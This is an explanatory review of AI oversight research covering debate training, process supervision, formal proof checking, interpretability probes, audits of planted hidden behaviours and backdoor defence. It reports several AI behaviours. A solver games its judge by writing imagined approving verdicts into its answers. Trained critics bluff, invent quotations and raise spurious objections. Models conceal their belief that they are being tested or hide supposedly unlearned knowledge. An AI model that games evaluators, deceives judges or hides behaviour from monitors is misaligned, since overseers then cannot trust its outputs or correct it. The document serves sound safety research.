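In the first two cases, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to evaluate the results. They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

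| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Judge's reliability during training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | fell steadily |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | stayed steady for much longer |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | no judge |

With the judge alone, accuracy peaked early and then declined while the reward kept increasing, as in the 100-round example. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher level and stayed there. Peak accuracy was only 2.1 percentage points higher with the critic, or 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and perfect feedback. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

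Slower training may explain some of that stability. To keep the two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. A model that changes more slowly will also take longer to find a judge's weak spots. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so none of them isolates the effect of slower training. Kenton and colleagues also calculate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they warn that this figure overstates the certainty because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

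The critic's effect is clearer in the transcripts. Without a critic, the solver learned to add commentary written as if a judge or opponent were approving its solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

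One of the solutions that fooled the judge concerns a secretary's in-box. The boss puts nine letters on the pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the problem asks how many orders are possible for the typing that remains. The model answered 128, which is the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are left. This assumes that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed it in the morning, or may type it after any number of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters are left, there are *k* + 2 possibilities, and adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. The model ended its solution with a series of imagined verdicts, including "Correct. Easy win", and the judge marked the solution correct.

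A critic could have refuted that solution in one sentence about letter 9. In one of the debates, the critic gave a similarly short refutation. The solver had found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a sum could go as low as about 3.62. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that a cubic equation in the problem needed three positive roots and would have only one real root at that value. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the answer.

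Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model learns tricks that work on almost every problem because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while each mathematical problem calls for different skills. They trained on a fifth of the data to test how well what was learned carried over to new problems. The model that learned from correct answers generalised much worse than before, but the ability to please the judge carried over fairly well.

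They also tried two simpler remedies without a critic. Hacking was faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell more sharply.

### Critics that bluff

The critic is rewarded only for votes the solver loses. If the critic confirms a correct solution, the judge will probably give the solver all eight votes, and the critic gets nothing. If the critic raises an unfounded objection that changes two votes, it gets 0.25. In one version of the instructions, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and it behaved just like a critic told to attack.

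In preliminary runs with no limit on the critique's length, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks until it won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restrains them. However, a critic limited to 100 words may not be able to explain a subtle error.

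Even with word limits, some critics used bold type and capital letters to tell the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic and irrefutable flaw, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper. They don't require the critic to be honest, comparing it to a "highly motivated defense attorney", and after training they keep only the solver's first answer. They worry that a word limit may also exclude substantive criticism.

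The critic's bluffing was worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply raised the weakened judge's accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge reached without a reply.

Wells and colleagues also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge, but with less reassuring results. Kenton and colleagues discuss this work as the closest to their own. The proposals became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with harsh and spurious critiques. In the longer version of the debate, the critic sometimes agreed with a solution at first and then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Kenton and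 colleagues note that the model could already solve most of the problems, and they suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words).

A spurious critique of this kind closely resembles a dishonest critic's claim that a long honest argument contains a mistake somewhere. If the judge believes it, the judge rejects a sound answer, which is a failure of completeness. The missed errors in Wen and colleagues' study were failures of soundness. Adding a critic can reduce failures of soundness but increase failures of completeness, and a critic has more to gain from vague accusations when the work is harder to check.

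One of Kenton and colleagues' prompts almost asks for such an accusation. It tells a critic who finds no error not to call the solution correct, because the error may be hard to isolate, and to point the judge to the part that most deserves attention. In one debate, the solution was correct and the critic only asked the judge to look carefully at a derivative. The solver replied that the derivative was standard, and the judge accepted the solution. That outcome was reasonable because the solution was a page of school calculus and the judge could check the step. The same request would help the judge very little with the 1,024-leaf argument.

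### Why proposals can improve while judges get worse

Wells and colleagues' proposals improved even as the judge rejected more of the correct ones. The likely reason is that this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above their average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, four right and four wrong, and a harsh critic persuades the judge to give the right ones only 0.2 and the wrong ones 0.1. The average is 0.15, so each right attempt scores 0.05 above it and each wrong one 0.05 below. The model still learns to prefer right answers, even though the judge rejects nearly everything.

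This only works if the critique lowers the scores of wrong solutions more than those of right ones. With the 1,024-leaf argument, the average scores of the sound and flawed versions can differ by at most 0.02, so training would barely favor the sound one.

### Does the critic need training?

In theory, debate improves on a second opinion because the critic learns alongside the proposer. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested for this benefit using best-of-*n* optimisation, a substitute for training that takes less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and a weaker model scored the exchanges. To approximate training, they selected the highest-scoring of *n* solutions for the proposer and the most damaging of *m* critiques for the critic.

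The experiment used 28 questions covering programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs that a computer can check. Without a critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval made the chosen solutions to the programming questions less accurate. On the puzzles it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so choosing by a weak judge's approval is not always harmful. Adding a critic countered judge hacking on the programming questions and the proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

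Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one barely changed overall accuracy. According to a follow-up comment under the post, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, which again suggests that most of the benefit comes from having criticism at all. But Arcadia Alignment tested too few questions to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

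Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the critic has to learn alongside the solver, after preliminary runs in which a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The two results are compatible if the proposer needs many rounds of training to learn to get past a fixed critic. Choosing the best of 20 solutions applies much less optimization pressure than a full training run, and it can't teach a model a trick that works across questions. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge both limits and suggest that a trained critic may matter only once the proposer has begun to exploit the fixed one.

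The programming questions also show when a stronger critic helps. One asked how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a network made of several equal branches. The proposed program used a formula that fitted the example in the question but was wrong in general. A weaker critic tried several small networks, found no failure, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger critic pointed to a network with two branches of length one, where the formula gives 6, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The critic was right that the formula fails there, but it gave the true answer as 4, which the judge evidently did not check. The answer is 5, because the first step from the centre reaches one end and reaching the other takes four more on average.

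### Flaws that someone could have found

As in the consultancy experiments, the raters and judges missed errors that somebody could have pointed out, such as the incorrect sum of 5, 8 and 28 and the assumption about letter 9. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could have caught an invented quotation by searching the story, or a faulty program by trying a harder input.

One of Arcadia Alignment's programming questions comes closer to an obfuscated argument. The program searched for the cheapest combination of machines, using a method that can miss it when costs rise and fall irregularly. In the most damaging critique, the critic identified this weakness and tried several inputs to demonstrate it, but the program got each one right. The critic concluded that the search could still go wrong in a larger case. Selecting stronger critiques lowered accuracy on this question. But unlike a critic of the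 1,024-leaf argument, this critic had a particular step to suspect, and software that tried thousands of small inputs would probably have found a failure.

A critic that knows the correct verdict may still fail to convince the judge, even when it can find the flaw. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, so it gained by agreeing with right answers and opposing wrong ones. When they rewarded it only for classifying solutions, it learned to do so reasonably well. Convincing the judge was much harder, and the critic improved slowly. Kenton and colleagues don't know whether the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too erratic for the critic to learn from.

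A critic of this kind is free to agree, so its disagreement would be useful even against an obfuscated argument. But developers would have to train it on problems with known answers and hope that it stays honest on the others. Kenton and colleagues did not test this.

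## Process supervision: rating every step of the reasoning

The judge that accepted 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28 gave the whole solution a single score. Under process supervision, each step gets its own score, so the correct steps around a faulty addition can't make up for it. The method usually works like this:

1. A model writes a solution as a series of short steps.
2. People read the steps in order and mark each one, stopping at the first mistake.
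3. Developers use the marks to train a process reward model, which estimates how likely each step of a new solution is to be correct.
4. A formula combines the estimates into one score. Developers can use it to pick the best of several solutions or to reward the model in training.

The formula is normally a product or a minimum. The product gives the probability that every step is correct, and the minimum is the estimate for the weakest step. For ten steps at 0.99 each, the product is 0.90 and the minimum is 0.99. For 1,024 such steps, the product is about 0.00003 and the minimum is still 0.99.

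### From school arithmetic to research proofs

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on each reasoning step with training on final answers alone. A model rewarded only for correct answers got 16.6% of the school-level problems wrong, and one trained on human-written solutions got 14.8% wrong. The models differed more in their reasoning, with a faulty step in 12.4% of the first model's correct answers and 4.4% of the second's, though raters often disagreed about what was faulty. One solution correctly concluded that someone who uses six face masks a day uses 12 in two days, but gave the false reason that "there are 2 days in a day".

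In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved on to MATH, a set of competition problems, and collected about 800,000 ratings of steps in 75,000 solutions. For each test problem, a model built on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions, and a reward model picked one. The reward model trained on step ratings picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. Scoring each solution by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores made little difference (77.6%), although the product slightly favours short solutions.

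To get the most out of their labellers, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The labellers therefore often knew that the conclusion was false but not where the argument failed. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in the same position. The labellers could find the mistake because each solution had only about 11 labelled steps.

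*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned the labellers' task into a test for AI models, which have to find the earliest wrong step or say that there is none. People with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics marked the solutions, which averaged only five to nine steps. Even with reference solutions, the experts disagreed so often that Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the material.

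*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test. It tried 29 AI verifiers on 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, in which experts had marked 1,860 steps as right or wrong. The best verifier, GPT-5, scored 86.5% on individual steps (the average of its accuracy on right steps and on wrong ones) and 70.6% at finding the first mistake. A process reward model that had scored 78.3 at finding the first mistake on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. The weaker verifiers failed mostly by marking nearly every step as correct.

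Some developers avoid paying people to label steps by having a model continue from a given step many times and counting how often it reaches the right final answer. Pandit and colleagues point out that this measures whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. The method also requires knowing the right answer, and an overseer faced with an obfuscated argument doesn't know it.

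### Reading every leaf

A rater who reads all 1,024 leaves of the flawed argument is certain to reach the false one. At a minute per leaf, this takes 17 hours. After twenty rounds of splitting instead of ten, it would take two years of nonstop reading. A trained reward model reads much faster than a person, but the AI still has to write out the entire argument.

Anyone who can have every step of an argument checked has no need of debate, as Barnes and Christiano noted. The trained checker they would use instead amounts to process supervision. When a reader suggested that debaters write out their arguments in advance and quote from each other's, Barnes replied that this was close to how debate would probably work in practice. But neither process supervision nor this form of debate works for an argument that is too long to write out.

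### Ten false objections

Reaching the false leaf is only useful if the rater's objection to it stands out. Suppose a rater always recognises a false leaf but also wrongly objects to 1% of sound ones. In a sound argument with 1,024 leaves, the rater will then object to about ten on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of no objections is 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or about 3 in 100,000. The table gives the chance that an entirely sound argument passes without an objection.

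| Sound steps wrongly rejected | 9 steps | 100 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 39% | 0.003% | practically never |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The judge who had time for only 20 checks accepted nearly every argument, good or bad. Checking every step restores soundness but loses completeness, because a rater who wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps rejects nearly all arguments, including honest ones. A rejection is therefore almost no evidence that an argument is flawed. An acceptance would be conclusive, but only about one honest argument in 30,000 is accepted.

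Ignoring a few objections brings the original problem back. If the overseer accepts any argument with at most 15 objections, an honest argument passes about 94% of the time and the flawed one about 90%, because one justified objection adds little to the ten mistaken ones.

It works better to have a second rater check each step the first one objects to. If the second rater also misjudges 1% of sound steps, independently of the first, only one sound step in 10,000 gets two objections, and the honest argument passes 90% of the time. The second rater has only about ten steps to read. So a 1% error rate doesn't rule out process supervision, provided that the raters make different mistakes.

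Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had an AI expand every step of a proof and accept the proof only if every expansion succeeded. Before rejecting a step as flawed, the AI had to re-examine its own objection. It rejected all ten flawed research proofs in the test, including two that had got past an AI that judged each proof as a whole. But it accepted only eight of the 11 valid ones. The three wrong rejections came from conventions that the proofs left unstated. In one, specialists would take it for granted that a certain group is linear (roughly, that matrices can represent it), but the AI did not assume this. Asking the same model again wouldn't help, since it lacks the convention. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using one AI to check another's work in economic theory, describes similar objections and warns that a flawed lemma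 would go unnoticed if both AIs accepted it.

Repeated checks by one model have given little protection in other tests too. Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts was barely better than one verdict, while letting the verifier reason for longer helped a lot. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran their verifier up to eight times and rejected a proof if any run found an error. Extra runs can only add objections, so this method catches more real errors but also raises more false alarms.

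Shared errors make the figure of 3 in 100,000 too pessimistic. Judging from Pandit and colleagues' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly faulted about 12% of sound steps. If these errors had been independent, only about a third of sound nine-step solutions would have passed. At least 80% of the entirely sound solutions did pass, so the false objections must have been concentrated in certain solutions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on simple logical proofs of up to a few hundred steps and found that length had little effect on accuracy. However, GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of the correct proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247. An honest argument with 1,024 steps may therefore have a much better chance of passing than the table suggests, but nobody seems to have measured this at that length.

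False objections do less harm in training than in judging a single argument. Over many solutions, random objections fall on many different sound steps, while a recognisable mistake is penalised nearly every time, so the model learns to avoid it. Training on many solutions helps less with obfuscated arguments, because the model can't tell the false leaf from the other 1,023. Penalising that leaf teaches the model that one particular claim was false, but its next argument will depend on different claims.

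### Can a single step fool the rater?

In a 2021 online discussion of debate, one participant worried that an AI searching for highly rated sentences would eventually find ones that exploit weaknesses in the human brain. Another commenter didn't expect this to happen if the AI could output only single steps of a mathematical proof and the rater couldn't see the earlier steps. A harder proof needs more steps, but the steps don't have to get harder. The commenter hoped that debate could do something similar with ordinary arguments.

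Some evidence supports this. Lightman and colleagues found that, on the easiest problems, choosing from more and more solutions eventually made the answer-trained reward model's choices slightly worse, while the step-trained model's choices did not get worse. Uesato and colleagues add that if people rate each action by itself, an AI gains nothing from an action that only makes later ratings more generous.

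However, Lightman and colleagues only chose among finished solutions, which is a much weaker test than training the model that wrote them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a process reward model is still a learned judge, which an AI can game much like a judge of whole answers. A single false step is also enough to lead a proof to a false conclusion. Suppose a rater misses 2% of false steps and an AI can try 200 different ones. If the misses are independent, the rater will miss at least one with a probability of about 98%. The commenter's hope seems reasonable for steps so simple that raters almost never misjudge them, but doubtful for other steps.

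### Faults in how the steps fit together

Hiding the earlier steps from the rater makes persuasion harder, but it also hides some mistakes. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a solution calculates *x* = 2 when *x* is 3. The later algebra may follow every rule, so it is unclear whether to call those steps correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore judges the correctness of the argument up to a given point instead of a single step, and treats everything after the first error as wrong.

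In other cases, the error is in how one step uses the result of another. Barkallah and colleagues describe a proof in which an early lemma shows that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step misquotes the lemma as showing that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. A rater who saw only the later step, with its misquoted premise, would have no reason to object.

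The flaw in an argument may also be something it leaves out. Pandit and colleagues found a proof that split a problem into cases but dealt with only one. An AI verifier approved the step, but a human expert noticed the missing case. Outside mathematics, the agent that computes hundreds of subgroup statistics and builds a paper around the most surprising one may get every calculation right. The fault is in how it selected that result, so it doesn't appear in any single calculation.

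Barnes and Christiano met this problem in their debates, where a dishonest debater could make a series of true claims that together suggested something false. They added a question to every round about which answer the claims supported, so that the honest debater could dispute the connection. A rater of steps can do the same if the author writes the connections down as further steps, such as "these are all the cases". Barkallah and colleagues have an AI rewrite a proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and reasoning, before checking them one by one. This makes the argument longer, which gives a fallible rater more chances to object. The method also depends on the AI rewriting the proof faithfully, and they added an optional round of repairs because it sometimes doesn't.

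The 1,024-leaf argument needs no such rewriting. Every connection in it, such as "A implies F", is already a separate claim, so its only fault is one false leaf.

### Proofs that a computer checks

With formal proof, the rater's error rate falls to practically zero. In a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. It accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, regardless of length. Process supervision therefore keeps both soundness and completeness for claims that the AI can prove formally.

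An obfuscated argument fails this test without anyone finding the flaw. The debater who defends F has to supply proofs of both "A" and "A implies F". One of these statements is false, so it has no proof, and the checker rejects the argument. In the RSA example, only the honest debater can supply a complete proof. The critic's complaint that there must be a mistake somewhere no longer affects the outcome.

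AI systems can now write formal proofs for hard problems. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) lists scores of 100% on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a university-level competition. It also notes that having seen some of the problems in training would affect how to interpret a model's score but not whether its proofs are correct. A model's motives don't affect whether a checked proof is correct either, so an overseer can accept one from an AI that they don't trust at all.

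The overseer still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose they ask for a program that sorts a list, and the AI proves that the program's output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement, because it doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. A person can often catch this kind of mistake, since a statement may be a few lines long even if its proof has thousands of steps. But a full specification for a large piece of software can be long enough for a harmful phrase to go unnoticed. An AI rewarded for finished proofs would also gain from choosing a statement that is easier to prove than the one intended.

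Checking by computer also requires some trust in the machinery. *The small Davenport constant of the Heisenberg group of order 343* (2026) reports a proof in algebra that relies on a very large computer search. Separate programs checked its 30 main certificates and almost ten million intermediate results. The proof still assumes that the computers and compilers work, that the encoding of the problem matches its documentation, and that the logic of the search and checking programs is right. The risk that one of these assumptions is false is small compared with the risk from a rater who misjudges one step in 100.

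Many proofs still exist only in prose. Barkallah and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the formal libraries were far from covering modern research mathematics, though further work can close that gap. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose but is trained on step labels produced with Lean, which are better than labels based on another model's judgements. But the verifier still only estimates whether a step is correct, so like any other rater it can mark correct steps as wrong.

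Most of what people want AI to do can't be given a complete formal proof. Lean could check the calculation in an argument about an iceberg, but not whether the calculation uses the forces that act on the ice. It could check the statistics in a review of caffeine research, but not whether a study's methods were good enough for the review to include it. People or AI judges have to judge such steps, and the arithmetic of false objections applies to their decisions.

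## Interpretability: judging an AI by its internal workings

Someone who rates an AI's steps sees only what the AI writes. But developers can also record all of the network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean. If an overseer could tell from the activations that a debater represents the claim F as false, the overseer could reject the 1,024-leaf argument without reading any of it.

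*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes a simple version of this idea. Goodfire took the difference between a model's average activations on simple made-up coding examples with cheating and on examples without it. This difference is a direction among the activations, and a small detector called a probe can score new activations by how far they point that way. One of the highest-scoring internet texts was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, so the direction seems to represent gaming a measure in general. The probes caught cheating that another model had missed when it read the written reasoning.

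Such readings matter more if models write down less of what they compute. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### What the model believes

Reliably reading a model's beliefs would help with completeness as well as soundness. If an AI were 90% confident in a right answer but, like the physicist, couldn't justify it to a layperson, an overseer could read that confidence directly and wouldn't need the justification. The same would apply to the model that translates Klingon.

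It is hard to know whether a probe reads a model's beliefs, because researchers can test it only on claims whose truth they already know. On those claims, a signal for "this is true" and a signal for "a careful expert would accept this" give the same readings. The readings differ when a careful expert would accept something false, which is the situation an obfuscated argument is designed to produce. Goodfire's task was easier in this respect, because people can recognise cheating in a simple program.

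A probe might also detect whether the model represents a step as false. If a debater had knowingly planted a false leaf, the reading would drop at that leaf, and the overseer could find it. This doesn't work for an obfuscated argument, because the debater can't tell which leaf is false. A perfect probe would give a probability of 1,023/1,024 for every leaf, including the false one. It would give the same readings for a sound argument whose steps the model was equally unsure about.

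If the model doesn't know whether F is true either, reading its belief about F won't settle the question. The overseer would learn only that the model is less certain than its argument suggests. Developers could still use this in training to stop rewarding confident arguments for guesses. However, a model trained against a monitor may learn to conceal what the monitor is meant to detect.

Other tools show which concepts a model uses to reach an answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out concepts from a model's middle layers, including intermediate results in its reasoning. With a good enough lens, an overseer could see when a debater's argument differs from the reasoning that led to its belief. But honest debaters also rebuild their reasoning for the judge, so such a difference wouldn't single out obfuscated arguments.

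### When small errors add up

An overseer who doesn't trust a probe could ask for an explanation of how the whole network reaches its answers. For a large network, that explanation would itself be a long argument, with many claims about the network's parts. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when every such claim has a small error.

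Gross and colleagues used networks small enough to check completely. Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest, which gives 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The researchers found that the networks give each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold for each increase of 1, and then copy the number with the most weight. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 38, for example, 40 gets about 12 times the weight of 38.

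They then used this explanation to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of the inputs right. A proof that relies on the explanation can skip most of the work, but it has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. The table gives averages over 151 networks.

| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
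| Use the network's division into three parts | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Use the full explanation, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2 million |

All four proofs are valid and concern the same networks, which are 99.9% accurate. An overseer who required a guarantee of 99% accuracy would have to run the network on every input, which is impossible for a large model. If that overseer relied on the shorter proofs, they would reject a network that works.

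Some of the loss comes from handling parts of the network separately, as the refinement that raised the guarantee from 35% to 70% shows. Suppose two parts of a network depend on the same number. For one value of that number, the first part contributes 10 points towards the right answer and the second contributes nothing. For another value, the second contributes 10 points and the first contributes nothing. The total is always 10, but a proof that handles the parts separately has to assume the worst for each, which gives a total of zero, even though the two worst cases can't occur together. The refinement moves most of what depends on the shared number into one part, so the proof no longer combines incompatible cases.

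Gross and colleagues couldn't always find such a repair. In one attempt, they simplified several of the network's components separately. The resulting error was small in practice, but the worst possible combination of the separate errors was orders of magnitude larger, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They call this problem compounding structureless errors.

The problem gets worse as networks get deeper. Suppose a network has 30 layers and the explanation of each may be off by 5% in either direction. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 27%. If every error is 5% too high, the result is 1.05³⁰ times what it should be, or more than four times. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a real network don't compound this way.

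An overseer then has much the same choice as a judge with two 1,024-leaf arguments. An overseer who assumes the worst will reject sound networks, while one who assumes that the errors cancel, as they usually do, will accept a network in which they don't. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. That seems reasonable for accidental noise, but it offers little protection against a fault that appears on very few inputs.

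These proofs may be more useful for comparing explanations than for certifying models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats them as a way to grade explanations that researchers have found by other means, since a more faithful explanation should allow a tighter guarantee. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this among their 151 networks. But the method requires a formal statement of what the network should do, which is easy to write for "output the largest number" but not for "draft a law that gives nobody hidden powers".

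### What circuit tracing leaves unexplained

Researchers' explanations of large language models are much less complete. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for building a more readable substitute for part of a model. The substitute has millions of "features", each of which ideally responds to one recognisable concept, such as the city of Copenhagen. On average, at most a few hundred are active at each word. For a given prompt, researchers can draw a graph of how these features influence one another and the model's next word.

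Three measurements give an idea of how much the method misses:

- The best substitute for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or found easy.
- The substitute's reconstruction of the original's internal signals had an average error of 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger one.
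- When the researchers changed a feature and looked one layer later, the effects in the substitute and the original were fairly similar. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections that make the substitute's output match the original exactly. The corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which influence other parts but are themselves unexplained. In one example, someone asked Haiku to write malware but garbled the spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

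The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words, which is sometimes the part that matters. For example, Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows the letter B, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Even an incomplete graph takes a long time to read. After the researchers remove the less important parts, a graph for a single word often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. To rule out one small fault, an overseer would have to check all of these, as well as the parts the method leaves unexplained.

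Two leading teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their group at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress directly. Lindsey's December 2026 update describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of incidents. A tool can serve these narrower goals without explaining the whole network.

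Some researchers, such as Cammarata, are more optimistic about full explanations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. An older image-recognition network had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but after ordinary improvements to its design, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. If the hypothesis is right, researchers may be able to study networks directly instead of through an imperfect substitute, and the error nodes would no longer be a problem.

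However, an overseer who understands each neuron in a network may still not understand the network as a whole, just as the 1,024-leaf argument is hard to check even though each leaf can be checked. To rule out a rare fault, the overseer would also need a manageable way to check how billions of neurons work together.

### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers can test narrower uses of interpretability by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and seeing whether an investigator discovers it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models, covering 14 behaviours, each instilled in two ways and with two levels of extra training against discovery. An AI investigator questions a model over several turns, with or without tools for examining the model's internals, and then names the behaviour it suspects.

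The investigator did best with tools that only helped it question the model from outside. Interpretability tools also helped with some models, especially those that had learned their habit from synthetic documents. So access to a model's internals doesn't always make an audit more successful, perhaps because a model with a habit tends to show it when asked enough questions.

More recent tools have done better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. They rewarded both copies when the reconstruction was close to the original. In an automated test on a deliberately misaligned model, investigators using this tool beat the baselines and could succeed even without seeing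 the model's training data. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

The descriptions are text, so an overseer still has to decide whether to believe them. One advantage over debate is that the reward doesn't depend on persuading anyone, but it doesn't depend directly on truth either. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public demonstration of the method, warns users that its explanations can be incorrect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings about Opus using independent methods.

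Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a model before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had added. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

In all these audits, the investigator looked for something the model had learned. A habit or a piece of hidden knowledge leaves some trace in the network, even if nobody has yet found it. An AI that writes an obfuscated argument hasn't learned where the flaw is, so success at finding planted behaviours is weak evidence that investigators could find such flaws.

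### Faults that nobody can find efficiently

Some faults are hard to detect even when they are present in the network and the overseer can inspect every part of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this problem with backdoors. A backdoor is a change that makes a program give a wrong answer on a particular input, called the trigger, while it behaves normally on almost all others. They define a game between an attacker and a defender:

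1. The attacker chooses a normal program that answers yes or no.
2. A random draw determines the trigger.
3. The attacker writes an altered program that gives the opposite answer on the trigger. It may differ from the normal program on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the normal program with a random input or the altered program with its trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the program in full.

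With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is small enough. How small ε must be depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of programs is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which programs in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension.

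The defender learns what a normal program would answer. To do this, the defender runs the suspicious program on a random sample of inputs, fits a new program to the results, and runs the new program on the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and raises the alarm if the majority answer differs from the suspicious program's. Suppose the VC dimension is a million and the altered program differs on one input in a billion. With samples of 200 million inputs, at most about one sample in five contains an altered answer, so most votes reflect normal behaviour, and the defender wins at least 98% of the time.

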